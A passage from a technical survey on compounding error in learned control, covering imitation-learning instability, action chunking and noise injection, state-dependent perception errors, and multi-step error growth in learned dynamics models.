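An imitator that copies the recorded action removes the influence of q on p that kept plant 1 stable. It must add its own reaction to p, say a·p. The growth factor of p is then 1.25 + a on plant 1 and −0.9375 + a on plant 2. Plant 1 is stable only if a is below −0.25, and plant 2 only if a is above −0.0625, so no value of a works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.156, gives a growth factor of size 1.09 on both plants. An imitator that took no action at all, not even the recorded one, would be safe on both plants but would imitate poorly.

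An algorithm can learn a linear policy exactly from noise-free data, so a deviation in p needs another source. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore add a second region of the state space, where the expert follows a nonlinear function that no finite set of recordings fully determines. Half of the runs start there. In those runs, the learned action is off by about ε_n, so the next state has a p of about that size instead of zero, and this deviation then grows.

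If the plant were known, the algorithm could avoid the problem by considering only policies that stabilise it. If the learned policy and the real plant together are exponentially incrementally stable, with constants C and ρ, the extra cost is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the error on the expert's states, regardless of the task's length. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and L = 1, that factor is 30. However, the recordings may not be enough to determine whether this stability condition holds.

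In a simulation, Simchowitz and colleagues trained networks on a four-dimensional version of the construction with slightly milder instability. They used 8,192 recordings and ran the policies for up to 32 steps. During training, the error on held-out recordings fell while the deviation in the loop rose. Plain behaviour cloning performed badly. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers, did better. Executing actions in chunks of 4 or 8 improved them further and eliminated the exponential growth in error. Random actions that ignored the state caused larger errors at first but smaller errors than every learned policy by the end, because the plant's own stability kept their effects bounded.

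The plant was designed to make imitation fail, so these results don't indicate how often real tasks behave this way. They show that the loop can be unstable even when the plant and the expert are stable and the test error is low.

### Policies and data that escape the bound

Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate the escapes with a single state variable, x_{t+1} = ±ρx_t + u_t, where the sign is unknown and ρ is above 1. Near zero, a smooth policy reacts roughly as u = kx, so if ρ = 1.1, the state's magnitude grows by a factor of about 1.1 + |k| per step for one of the two signs.

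A policy that depends on time can alternate between −1.1x and +1.1x, one of which cancels the deviation exactly within two steps. A policy with memory can use the plant's first response to determine the correct sign. A policy with neither time dependence nor memory can still succeed if it reacts abruptly, switching the sign of its reaction between ever narrower bands around zero. The deviation then never exceeds 4.84 times its initial size.

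Randomness that depends on the state also helps, but it can leave rare, large deviations. If the policy chooses between +1.1x and −1.1x by tossing a coin, the deviation vanishes with probability one half at each step and otherwise grows by a factor of 2.2. After ten steps it survives in only one run in 1,024, but in that run it is about 2,700 times its original size. A further theorem shows that such deviations still limit a broad class of smooth random policies. Under a measure that gives extra weight to large costs, their error in the loop shrinks more slowly with additional recordings than their error on the expert's states.

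These tricks defeat one particular construction, but better data helps more broadly. If the expert's states are "well spread" (roughly, they have a smooth probability density with little weight near its edges), the error from plain behaviour cloning of a smooth expert grows only linearly with T. This holds even if the plant is unstable without feedback, as long as the expert stabilises it. The recordings of the two plants are not well spread, because p is always zero in them.

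### Action chunks for stable plants

Zhang and colleagues analyse two common practices that work this way. The first is to execute actions in chunks. In the two-plant example, the harmful feedback acts at every step. A policy that executes chunks reacts only at the start of each one, and the plant's own stability shrinks the deviation before the next chunk begins.

Suppose each new plan can multiply a deviation by up to 10, and the plant alone then multiplies it by 0.9 at each step. A chunk of 22 steps is enough to bring the deviation back to its earlier size or below. If a new plan can multiply the deviation by up to 100, the chunk needs 44 steps. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the amplification, as in the theorem.

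The theorem assumes that the plant is exponentially incrementally stable without feedback and that the policies are Lipschitz. It also assumes that each chunk is what some policy would do on an internal model of the plant which that policy stabilises. The model need not resemble the real plant. If the chunks are long enough, the squared deviation summed over the run is then at most a constant times the squared error on the expert's states, and the constant doesn't depend on the horizon. Zhang and colleagues leave open how to make a trained network satisfy the assumption about the internal model.

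A policy that predicts a long sequence but executes only the first action before replanning is still in the setting of the lower bound. Experiments on robomimic's tool-hanging task support this. With full state information and 100 demonstrations from a deterministic expert, executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while prediction length mattered much less. On a simulated running "cheetah", which is unstable without feedback, executing chunks gave very poor results.

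Zhang and colleagues attribute the success with robot arms to a fast built-in controller that tracks the positions the policy commands, so that the arm and controller together form a stable system. Goyal found that clearly contracting states are rare in such tasks, which casts some doubt on whether this stability holds throughout a task.

### Noise injection for unstable plants

For plants that are unstable without feedback, the lower bound rules out every option except changing the recordings. In the second practice, the engineer adds random noise to the expert's actions in half of the demonstrations before the actions reach the plant, but records the actions the expert intended. The training data then contains small deviations together with the expert's corrections.

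The theorem holds when the expert stabilises the plant, the plant and the policies are smooth, and the noise stays below a level set by that smoothness. The squared deviation summed over the run is then at most a constant times T/σ² times the squared error on the mixed recordings, where T is the horizon and σ is the size of the noise. The bound grows linearly with the horizon, and more noise tightens it, up to the permitted level.

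Such crude noise is enough because the policy's errors and the injected noise both enter the plant through the actions, and the same matrix products multiply both in the unrolled sum from the error recursion. The noise therefore pushes the state furthest in the directions where the policy's errors would grow most, which is where the network most needs examples. The undisturbed half of the demonstrations also matters because, on a nonlinear plant, noise shifts the average path away from the intended one. Training only on noisy runs can then leave an error that a perfect fit to the recordings would not remove.

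On the cheetah, adding noise of about 0.4 to each action, on a scale from −1 to 1, improved the imitation when the recordings kept the intended actions, but was catastrophic when they kept the noisy ones. Noise injection collects all its data in one go, yet it performed about as well as DAgger, and on a simulated humanoid DAgger was sometimes worse. All of these experiments were in simulation and used trained policies as experts. Zhang and colleagues note that equal noise in every direction may be undesirable for highly dexterous robots.

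### Other explanations of why chunks help

Two groups argued in 2026 that stability is only part of the reason why chunks work. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compared chunks with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. These are the success rates on the 90 simulated tasks of the Libero-90 benchmark and on tool hanging:

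| Policy | Libero-90 | Tool hanging |
|---|---|---|
| One action from the current observation | 68.9% | 28.0% |
| Chunks | 89.2% | 75.2% |
| Fixed delay | 94.0% | 51.6% |
| Delay chosen at random at each step | 93.6% | 71.8% |

On Libero-90, acting on old observations is enough, and the policy does not need to execute a chunk of actions open-loop. Lazzati and colleagues give two reasons. First, human demonstrators pause, for instance to check their grip before pulling a drawer. The current image alone does not show how long the pause has lasted, but an image from before the pause helps the policy time its next move. Second, the robot had drifted less when an older observation was taken, so that observation looks more like the training data.

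When the plant and the policy are each 1-Lipschitz, delay and action chunks provably limit drift equally well. Without either, a deviation can at most double per step, so over T steps it can grow by a factor of up to 2^T. Chunks or delays of k steps reduce this bound to (k + 1)^{T/k}, provided that the network predicts all the actions well. For T = 100 and k = 10, the bound falls from about 10^30 to 3 × 10^10. Neither figure is useful as a prediction, but the equal bounds support the claim that much of the reduction in drift comes from using old observations.

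A fixed delay performs much worse than chunks on tool hanging, so that task needs a further explanation. Lazzati and colleagues propose that a network trained on chunks learns many relations between past observations and present actions, and that using all of them works like an ensemble of models. The random-delay result fits this well. However, averaging the predictions directly reached only 42.2 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with a simple ensemble effect.

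Zeng and colleagues attribute the advantage of action chunks mainly to the demonstrators' memory. They trained policies that receive two frames, using demonstrations from scripted experts whose choices depended only on what the policy receives. On all four simulated tasks, these policies did best when they executed one action at a time, or close to it. With human demonstrations, chunks of intermediate length were best. On a furniture-assembly task, adding hidden pauses and repeated alignment moves to the scripted expert's behavior restored the advantage of chunks.

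They also tested compounding error directly on that task. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy that imitated the memory-free expert did best with chunks of four actions. The best chunk length changed only slightly when demonstrations increased from 200 to 1,000, or after three rounds of a DAgger variant in which an expert corrected failed runs. A longer memory made a bigger difference. With 1,000 demonstrations, policies that received 12 to 20 frames and executed fewer than four actions at a time succeeded in 93.2 per cent of runs, compared with 90.6 per cent for the best policy with two frames.

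This seems to contradict the result of Zhang and colleagues, whose expert also had no memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Zhang's learner had too few demonstrations, or that discarding the expert's failed runs, about 30 per cent of the total, made the remaining runs look dependent on history. The first explanation fits Zeng's own result at 100 demonstrations. Most plausibly, drift matters more than the demonstrators' memory when data is scarce, and less when data is plentiful. The exponential lower bound therefore seems to describe a real danger, but not the usual outcome on manipulation tasks with a few hundred demonstrations.

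### Networks trained offline and added to a controller

The same problem arises when a network supplements a conventional controller instead of imitating an expert. Lippi distinguishes three errors in this setting. The closed-loop identification error arises during data collection, when a controller has to keep an unstable plant safe. The controller's actions respond to disturbances, so the network can fit the disturbances along with the plant. The action error arises at deployment, when the network's own actions move the plant away from the states in the training data. The tracking error arises when a network keeps learning while the best parameters keep changing. Lippi defines it as the gap between the current and the best parameters, but measures it as the mean squared difference between the plant's state and its target.

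The test plant is a Duffing oscillator, a model of a spring that stiffens as it stretches:

x_{k+1} = 1.05x_k + 0.15x_k³ + u_k + w_k

A conventional controller first made the plant follow a small wave of amplitude 0.3 for 150 steps. At that size the cubic term is at most about 0.004, so it hardly appears in the training data. The target then became a much larger wave. Lippi ran this 100 times, and the frozen network diverged in 64 runs. The average tracking errors in the other 36 were:

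| Controller | Mean squared tracking error |
|---|---|
| Conventional controller alone | 0.204 |
| With a frozen network | 0.122 |
| With a network that keeps learning | 0.0044 |
| Same, learning rate too low | 0.710 |
| Same, high learning rate and no limit on the updates | 19.3 |

The frozen network appears to improve on the conventional controller only because the table leaves out the runs in which the network failed. Continued learning helped greatly, but only at a suitable speed. In a separate comparison, a classical adaptive controller without a neural network reached 0.0062, so the experiment is better evidence for adaptation than for networks. Another frozen model, identified with a method that removes the bias from data collection, still distorted the wave's amplitude by 48 per cent, so the action error remained after the identification error was removed.

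However, the experiment doesn't isolate the shift that the network causes. The larger target wave would have taken the plant to unfamiliar states even if every action had been perfect, and Lippi's figure of 64 failures includes this effect.

Lippi's proof has a narrower reach than the experiment. It approximates the deviation caused by wrong parameters as

Δx ≈ (I − Φ)⁻¹ Λθ̃

Here θ̃ is the parameter error, Λθ̃ is its direct effect on the next state, and Φ is the closed-loop Jacobian, the same matrix as A_t in the error recursion. The formula is the sum of a geometric series, like 0.1/(1 − 0.9) earlier, and holds only if Φ stays constant.

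On the Duffing oscillator, Φ varies a great deal with x. It is 0.45 + 0.45x², counting only the part of the controller that responds to the current error, with a gain of 0.6. The formula multiplies a constant action error by 1.8 at x = 0 and by 10 at x = 1. Beyond x = 1.11, Φ exceeds 1 and the formula no longer applies. Lippi also requires the eigenvalues of Φ to lie inside the unit circle at every step, but the alternating matrices P and Q meet that condition and deviations still grow without limit.

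Lippi acknowledges that a changing Jacobian requires incremental stability or a limit on how fast the Jacobian varies. In one simulated run, the computed sensitivity of the state to the network's parameters reached 4 × 10^14, although the theorem gives a bounded value. Lippi attributes this to a small initial shift that moved the plant out of the region where the approximation holds. The theorem can describe that first shift but can't predict which runs will diverge.

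## Perception errors that depend on where the system is

Like a policy's wrong actions, a perception network's wrong readings can lead the system into unfamiliar states, even when the controller using those readings is sound.

### How camera errors differ from sensor noise

A camera network's error tends to depend on the system's state, like the misreading caused by the shadow on the bend. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) writes this error as e(x), an unknown but fixed function of the true state x. A car moves only a little between frames, so x hardly changes and e(x) usually stays about the same. Filters, however, usually treat sensor noise as independent from step to step.

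How long an error persists depends on its cause. *The missing link* (2021), a safety argument for perception in automated driving, considers a car that misplaces an oncoming vehicle in several frames, misjudges its speed and turns left in front of it. Misplacements caused by rain are independent from frame to frame, but those caused by the oncoming car's reflective surface keep happening. If one frame in ten is bad, the probability of five bad frames in a row is 1 in 100,000 when the frames are independent, but 1 in 10 when the cause is that one car in ten has a surface that confuses the network. An attacker can also create a lasting error by altering the scene.

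In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that detecting the vehicle more often prevented collisions only until the detection rate reached about 75 per cent. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more. A long gap gives a deviation time to compound. For example, if a deviation is multiplied by 0.5 in each frame with a detection and by 1.1 in each frame without one, a network that misses every other frame still reduces the deviation to 0.55 times its size every two frames. If the network instead misses 20 frames in a row and then detects the vehicle in the next 20, the miss rate is the same, but the deviation grows 6.7-fold before any correction.

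*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a stability condition that keeps the mean squared deviation of such loops bounded. The paper's model switches at random between modes such as detecting and missing, and adds white noise to the readings. If a single-variable deviation grows at a rate of 0.1 per second during a miss, the condition requires misses to last less than 5 seconds on average. Making misses rarer doesn't relax this limit, because the occasional very long miss dominates the mean square. However, the chance of a miss in this model doesn't depend on where the car is, so the model leaves out the effect of the car's movement on the error.

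### A bound on the distance from the data

That effect is circular: the error moves the system away from the training data, and the greater distance enlarges the error. Whether the process settles depends on three numbers. Let d be the largest distance from the data during a run, and suppose that the perception error at that distance is at most e0 + s·d. Here e0 is the error on the training data and s is how fast the error rises with distance. Suppose also that errors of size e push the state at most g·e away from the data, where g is the loop's gain from perception error to distance. Then

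d ≤ g·(e0 + s·d)

and if g·s is below 1, rearranging gives

d ≤ g·e0/(1 − g·s)

With g = 2, e0 = 0.05 and s = 0.3, the bound is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The error at that distance is at most 0.125, two and a half times the error on the training data. The argument isn't circular, because an error affects only later states. If the distance has been at most 0.25 so far, the errors have been at most 0.125, so the next distance is also at most 2 × 0.125 = 0.25.

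The bound grows quickly as g·s approaches 1. It is 0.5 for s = 0.4 and 1.0 for s = 0.45, and there is no bound for s = 0.5. With s = 0.5, an error of 0.05 allows a distance of 0.1, which allows an error of 0.1 and a distance of 0.2, and each further round adds 0.1 to the distance. A component test on images like the training images measures e0, which is the same in all three cases.

The earlier one-variable loop, with a growth factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.1 + 0.15δ, has a gain of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Its g·s is therefore 1.5 and no bound exists, which agrees with its actual growth factor of 1.05. But a missing bound doesn't prove that a loop will fail. For example, a network that exaggerates the offset as the car drifts outwards makes the controller steer back harder, which may help.

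### A guarantee for loops that stay near their data

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, proved a bound of this kind for plants with known linear dynamics:

x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + Hw_k

The camera image z_k is an unknown function of the state x_k. A learned perception map p estimates Cx_k, the part of the state to be read from the image, such as the position. Its error is e_k = p(z_k) − Cx_k. A linear controller treats p(z_k) as a noisy sensor measurement.

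Dean and colleagues set e0 to a bound on the error at the training points. To estimate s, they collect a second set of images, densely spaced within a radius r of each training point, and find the steepest rise in error per unit of distance. A finite sample can miss the steepest rise, so they add a margin that shrinks as the samples get denser. Sampling at a resolution of a tenth of the radius takes about 100 images per training point in two dimensions and 10,000 in four. The margin also depends on the Lipschitz constant of the error function, which the engineer must assume or estimate separately.

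The gain g comes from a "system-level" description of the loop. Like the unrolled error recursion, it is a weighted sum over the past, here of disturbances and perception errors:

x_k = Σ_{t=1}^{k} [Φ_w(t)Hw_{k−t} + Φ_e(t)e_{k−t}]

Φ_e(t) is the effect of a perception error on the state t steps later, including the feedback in between. For a single state variable and a single reading, g is the sum of the absolute values of Φ_e(t). If an error of 1 displaces the state by 1 at the next step and the displacement halves at each step after that, g is 2. Because g covers the worst sequence of errors, the bound holds for constant, random and adversarial errors. The designer can choose Φ_w and Φ_e directly, subject to linear equations set by the plant, and then compute the controller that produces them. A limit on g is therefore a convex constraint, which standard optimisation software can handle.

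The theorem also allows for a distance n from the data that the system would reach even with perfect perception, for instance because the planned route is new. The state then stays within

(n + g·e0)/(1 − g·s)

of the data, provided that this is at most r, the radius in which s is valid. In the example with g = 2 and s = 0.3, a planned distance of 0.1 doubles the bound from 0.25 to 0.5. The perception error is at most (e0 + s·n)/(1 − g·s), though the printed theorem omits the factor s before n, apparently by mistake. A designer can lower g by making the controller respond less to the camera, but this usually makes it follow the route less closely.

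Dean and colleagues show that, for a certain class of loops, the condition g·s < 1 can't be weakened without knowing more about the error, even though worst-case bounds like this one are often too cautious. If g·s is 1 or more, some error function with slope s stops the system from settling at its target. Their example is a double integrator, a point mass that the controller pushes back and forth.

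The experiments used the same kind of plant in two dimensions, with either synthetic images of a blurry white circle or dashboard-camera images from the CARLA driving simulator. Dean and colleagues tested a linear map on the synthetic images. For the CARLA images, they tested a convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images and a visual odometry system, which estimates position by matching image features against a map built from about 200 reference images. For all three, the error rose with distance from the training data roughly as the theory assumes.

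In 200 runs of each controller, those designed with the limit on g stayed near the training data. Two standard designs without it, one for random noise and one for worst-case noise of fixed size, drove the system away from the data until perception failed. The second design's failure suggests that allowing for worst-case errors isn't enough if the design ignores their growth with distance from the data. The "car" was a point mass with realistic images, so the experiments show the mechanism but provide little evidence about real vehicle dynamics.

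### How much data a controller needs to trust its camera

A certainty-equivalent controller treats the perception estimate as exact. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) analyzes how much data is needed to make this acceptable.

A closed loop can become unstable even when the average perception error is low. Dean and Recht describe an unstable plant whose perception is exact throughout an interval except at a single point, where it returns zero, so the average error over the interval is zero. A suitable reference path can take the plant through that point. The controller then misses one correction, and the state reaches the edge of the interval. Perception returns zero there too, so the controller does nothing and the deviation grows without limit.

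Dean and Recht therefore bound the error at every point of a region. Their method estimates position as a weighted average of the positions recorded with similar-looking training images. To collect these images, an engineer drives the plant to points spread evenly over the region, using a second, noisier position sensor to steer and to label the images. With T images, the controller's cost exceeds that of the same controller with perfect perception by at most an amount proportional to

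(1/T)^{1/(p+4)}

apart from a logarithmic factor. Here p is the number of state dimensions that determine the image. The excess is also proportional to the loop's sensitivity to measurement error. Halving it takes 2^{p+4} times as many images, which is 64 times for a camera that moves in a plane without turning and 1,024 times for one with all six degrees of freedom. This is an upper bound for one simple method, and a system that exploits the geometry of the scene may need far less data.

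The guarantee also requires the system to stay inside the sampled region. In simulation, Dean and Recht trained the method on 2,000 images from a drone camera flying circles with radii of 35 to 45 metres. The drone performed well when following an ellipse inside this band. When they narrowed the ellipse to 32 metres on one axis, the drone entered a sparsely sampled area, its perception errors grew, and it left the region. It briefly regained accurate perception but did not recover.

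A simulated car failed on a route that lay entirely within the positions sampled for training. Its images depended on heading as well as position, and the training data didn't cover headings densely. A mapping system that added new images to its database while driving completed the same route.

### What filtering removes and what it leaves

Averaging removes independent noise but not a constant bias, and camera errors usually fall between the two. Suppose the earlier 5-centimetre error has a correlation of 0.95 between successive frames, and that this correlation decays geometrically with the time between frames. Averaging 100 frames then reduces the error only to about 2.8 centimetres, as much as averaging about three independent frames would. A filter designed for independent errors would calculate an error of only half a centimetre, as before, so the controller would give the estimate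 far too much weight.

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features*, found this correlation between errors in sensor data from a real runway approach. They had to space measurements one second apart, or one frame in 30 at 30 frames per second, to bring the correlation below a third of its maximum. With this spacing, a Kalman filter halved the stated uncertainty in each of the three position coordinates, and each coordinate's uncertainty still matched its actual errors. The stated joint uncertainty for all three coordinates matched the errors before filtering but not after. The data came from a single approach, so we can't tell from it how common the problem is.

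A filter can also account for noise that varies with the state. *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (2025) uses a generalised Kalman filter to do this, partly because a fixed worst-case bound can make a controller needlessly cautious in some regions. But knowing that readings are noisier in one place doesn't remove a steady bias there. Consistency checks can miss similar errors. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a monitor that checks whether a network's runway measurements are compatible with the known geometry of the scene. If all the pixel errors are perfectly correlated, the measurements can fit a wrong position exactly, and the monitor cannot detect the fault.

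Filtering can introduce errors because an estimate that relies on past readings lags behind a moving target. *Autonomous UAV Landing on a Heaving Platform Using Gated Recurrent Unit Prediction* (2026) reports that a filter reduced the noise in a drone's camera measurements but left a systematic lag in its vertical position and velocity estimates. In *Barrier-Shaped Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Landing on a Heaving Ship Deck* (2026), the camera-based vertical velocity lagged motion-capture measurements by about 0.49 seconds. Its error was 0.15 ± 0.22 metres per second, which is large given that a touchdown faster than 0.5 metres per second counts as a failure. Shifting the recorded estimates earlier in time removed 91 per cent of the error variance, so most of the apparent noise was due to delay.

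A delay produces an error that depends on the motion. If the relative vertical acceleration is 0.4 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.49 seconds makes the velocity estimate wrong by about 0.2 metres per second. In ten of the camera-guided landings, the delayed estimate triggered a safety mechanism that sent the drone back to hover, and it landed on the second descent. The true safety margin was positive every time, so the error only delayed these landings by a few seconds.

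### Control with error bounds that vary by place

Several recent methods estimate how large the perception error can be at each state and pass this estimate to the controller or the safety analysis. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) obtained tighter safety guarantees this way on the mountain car, a standard control problem.

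*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) extends the system-level approach to nonlinear plants. It uses a pretrained vision network to compress each image into a few numbers that are approximately a linear function of the state, then fits a polynomial in the state that bounds nearly all the observed errors. The planner chooses the route and the feedback together. It keeps the whole range of possible trajectories clear of obstacles and can avoid places where perception is poor.

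They tested this on a simulated car in a parking lot with an overhead camera and a nearly opaque patch in the middle of the view. Each controller made 50 runs from each of 15 starting states:

| Controller | Reached the goal safely | Violated a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| VISION-SLS | 98.53% | 1.6% |
| Plans as if perception were perfect | 93.47% | 6.53% |
| Seeks good views but keeps no safety margin | 48.13% | 55.87% |

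The certainty-equivalent controller in the second row drove through the hidden area, while VISION-SLS went around it. Safety margins mattered more than good views in this test, as the third row shows. On a simulated quadrotor, the certainty-equivalent controller and VISION-SLS both succeeded in every run, so planning around perception error doesn't always change the outcome.

VISION-SLS would never violate a constraint if all its assumptions held. The fitted error bound is a likely reason for the 1.6 per cent violation rate. When Leeman and colleagues fitted the bound to 50 images, it covered the true error at 91.4 per cent of 500 test states. With 500 or more images, it did so at 99 per cent. They also ran the method on a real wheeled robot in an office, where it avoided the furniture in all three runs.

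Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, leave the perception network and the controller unchanged and correct the readings passed between them. They start from a "perception contract", which gives the set of readings the network might produce in each state. Engineers have used such contracts to verify lane keeping and drone landing, and others have applied a related idea to a camera-guided taxiing aircraft. The controller has no access to the true state while it runs, so Miao and colleagues train a second network to estimate which states could have produced the current reading. The controller then acts on the riskiest of these, for example the shortest plausible distance to the car ahead.

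In simulated cruise control under conditions that included rain and fog, the correction prevented a safety violation in 33 of 45 scenarios that had been unsafe without it. Corrected runs took 2.8 per cent longer on average. Miao and colleagues suggest that the correction failed in the other 12 because the estimated set of states sometimes did not include the true state.

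## Learned models of the plant and how their uncertainty is carried forward

A network that replaces the dynamics function f can accumulate error before the plant moves. To predict 50 steps ahead, a planner gives the network the current state and an action, then repeatedly feeds the predicted next state back in with the next action. Such a simulated run is usually called a rollout. If the first prediction is slightly wrong, the second starts from the wrong state and adds an error of its own.

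### A bound on multi-step prediction error

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, bound this growth. Suppose the model's one-step prediction is wrong by at most Δ for every state and action, and the model multiplies the distance between two states by at most K. After n steps with a fixed sequence of actions, the error is at most

Δ(1 + K + K² + … + K^{n−1})

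The proof splits the error at each step into two parts. The first arises because the model starts from a predicted state instead of the true one, and it is at most K times the previous error, where K is the model's Lipschitz constant. The second is the error the model would make even from the true state, which is at most Δ. Swapping the roles of model and plant gives the same bound with the plant's Lipschitz constant, so the smaller of the two constants can be used. With Δ = 0.01, the bound after 50 steps is 0.1 for K = 0.9, 0.5 for K = 1, 2.1 for K = 1.05 and 455 for K = 1.2.

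The theorem also covers some plants that move at random. For these, it measures error by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn the model's distribution into the plant's. If a plant randomly adds or subtracts 1 and the model adds or subtracts 1.01, this distance is 0.01. Total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, can be 1 in such a case, the same as for a very inaccurate model.

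The bound is exact for some linear models but far too high for others. The stable matrix [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] from the discussion of contraction has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of 2.1. With Δ = 0.01, the bound after 50 steps exceeds 10^14, while the true error never exceeds 0.1. The bound is also pessimistic because it assumes a fixed action sequence, which leaves out feedback. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) bounds the error in predicted reward using a growth factor for the policy and the model together, so a policy that steadies the simulated runs also tightens the bound.

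### Measured compounding error

In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) trained networks on 100 runs of a linear plant with three state variables and all eigenvalues set to a chosen value. They then compared long predictions with 100 new runs to measure how the prediction error grew. When the eigenvalues were well below 1, the error soon levelled off. As they approached 1, accuracy fell quickly, and above 1 the errors grew too fast to plot.

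More noise in the plant raised the error without making it diverge faster. Adding state variables made little difference as long as the norm of the plant's matrix stayed limited. When the norm grew with the number of state variables, the error rose rapidly even though every eigenvalue stayed at 0.5. Eigenvalues describe the eventual decay, but a large norm allows a lot of growth first.

An error that has levelled off can still be large. In this experiment, the effect of the actions changed at random from run to run, so no network could learn it, and always predicting zero worked about as well as using the trained networks. Predictions for a stable plant can't be wrong by much more than the range of states the plant visits, which is enough to make the error level off. Lambert and colleagues say that the error usually levels off after the predictions have already become useless for control.

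The experiments also used recordings from a 27-gram quadrotor and a walking robot. On the quadrotor, a model trained on data from a slower control loop predicted a given number of steps more accurately than one trained on data from a faster loop, although those steps covered more time. In the simulated robot tasks, no type of model was consistently best. The choice of network mattered less than the plant's dynamics.

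### Short runs and frequent replanning

One response is to keep simulated runs short. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) uses a learned model to produce practice data for a policy that learns by trial and error. Earlier methods often simulated from the start of the task. The paper's method, MBPO, starts each run from a state that the real system (a physics simulator in their tests) has visited, and simulates only k steps.

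Their bound on the gap between simulated and real reward simplifies to a constant times

γ^k ε_π/(1 − γ) + kε_m

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards, ε_π measures how far the current policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and ε_m is the model's one-step error under the current policy. A longer run relies less on old data but adds model error at every step. Going from k to k + 1 steps improves the bound only if γ^k ε_π is larger than ε_m. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best run length is 69 steps for a model error of 0.05 and 11 steps for 0.09. If the model error is above 0.1, the bound is best with no model steps.

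Nobody knows ε_m for a new policy in advance. A cautious estimate adds 2ε_π to the error on the old data. This sum always exceeds ε_π, so k = 0 always gives the best bound. Janner and colleagues therefore measured how the model's error rises as the policy changes. The error rose less for models trained on more data, and they use this result to justify short runs.

On a simulated one-legged hopper, the best schedule lengthened the simulated runs from 1 to 15 steps during training. Single-step runs kept much of the benefit, 200-step runs did worse, and 500-step runs were too inaccurate for effective learning. On a four-legged "ant", MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to match the performance a leading model-free method reached in 3 million. A later method, *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024), estimates where the model is reliable and adapts the simulated runs accordingly.

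Replanning limits the effect of model error while the controller is running. Suppose the plant follows x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t + u_t + 0.05, and the model is correct except that it lacks the constant 0.05. If the state starts at zero and should stay there, the model predicts that no action is needed. If the controller carries out 25 planned actions without measuring the state, the state reaches 4.9. If it measures the state at every step and replans to return it to zero, the state stays at 0.05. Each measurement discards the accumulated prediction error, but the error of the latest step remains. Each plan also depends on predictions over its whole horizon, which Lambert and colleagues put at 20 to 30 steps in most such work.

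### Longer runs in recent world models

Training can also prepare a model for its own prediction errors. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) train a world model that predicts from camera images. One network compresses each image into a short vector, and a second predicts how that vector changes with each action. During training, the second network runs for several steps on its own outputs, so it learns from inputs that already contain its errors. The loss averages the squared errors over all the steps.

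On a simulated arm that has to reach a target position, the planner succeeded in 83.5 per cent of runs with this training and 24.5 per cent with ordinary one-step training. The definition of the state had an even larger effect. Nath's model takes as input the compressed image and its recent rates of change, and success fell to 1 per cent when these were replaced with a plain history of two images.

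These tests required whole tasks, whereas earlier work often tested short segments. Three other world models succeeded between 17 and 40.5 per cent of the time on the arm. With two arms stretching a rope, Nath's model succeeded 93.75 per cent of the time and the best of the others 25 per cent. On Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, Nath's model succeeded only 51.5 per cent of the time, though the others stayed below 3 per cent. Nath and colleagues blame the planner, which measures progress by straight-line distance between compressed images. Long rollouts have become more useful than they were in 2019, but the method still fails about half the time on a task with many changes of contact.

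### Ignorance and randomness over many steps

To keep clear of obstacles, a planner needs an estimate of how wrong a prediction might be. The possible error depends heavily on whether the uncertainty comes from ignorance or from randomness.

Suppose the state moves by an unknown drift d at every step, x_{t+1} = x_t + d, and the best estimate of d is zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The drift never changes, so after 50 steps the state has a standard deviation of 5. If a program draws a new d at every step instead, the standard deviation is only 0.71. These figures match the earlier ones for constant and random-sign errors at a growth factor of 1. After 200 steps, the two standard deviations are 20 and 1.4.

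If there is a wall 2 units away and the drift is normally distributed, the chance that the state is beyond the wall at step 50 is 34 per cent. The program that redraws the drift would report 0.2 per cent.

PETS, the planning method from *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, simulates 20 copies of the state, called particles, with an ensemble of five networks. In the variant described earlier, each particle keeps one network for the whole run. In another variant, each particle picks a network at random at every step. If the five networks predict drifts of −0.14, −0.07, 0, 0.07 and 0.14 per step, particles that start at zero and keep their network end up at −7, −3.5, 0, 3.5 and 7 after 50 steps. Particles that switch mostly end up within 1.5 of zero.

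In the PETS experiments, the propagation method made only a small difference to the reward, probably because the planner compares actions by their average reward, which depends less on the spread than the probability of a collision does. The choice of model mattered more. Ensembles of networks that also predict randomness did best on all tasks except balancing a pole on a cart. MBPO redraws the network at every step too. This is harmless in runs of one step, but in the drift example it would understate the spread of a 15-step run by a factor of 3.9.

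When only a single number d is unknown, a simple fix is to treat it as a second state variable that never changes. Any method that tracks how x and d vary together will then give the correct spread of 5. A network has far too many uncertain parameters for this, so we have to use an ensemble instead.

### Four ways to carry a distribution forward

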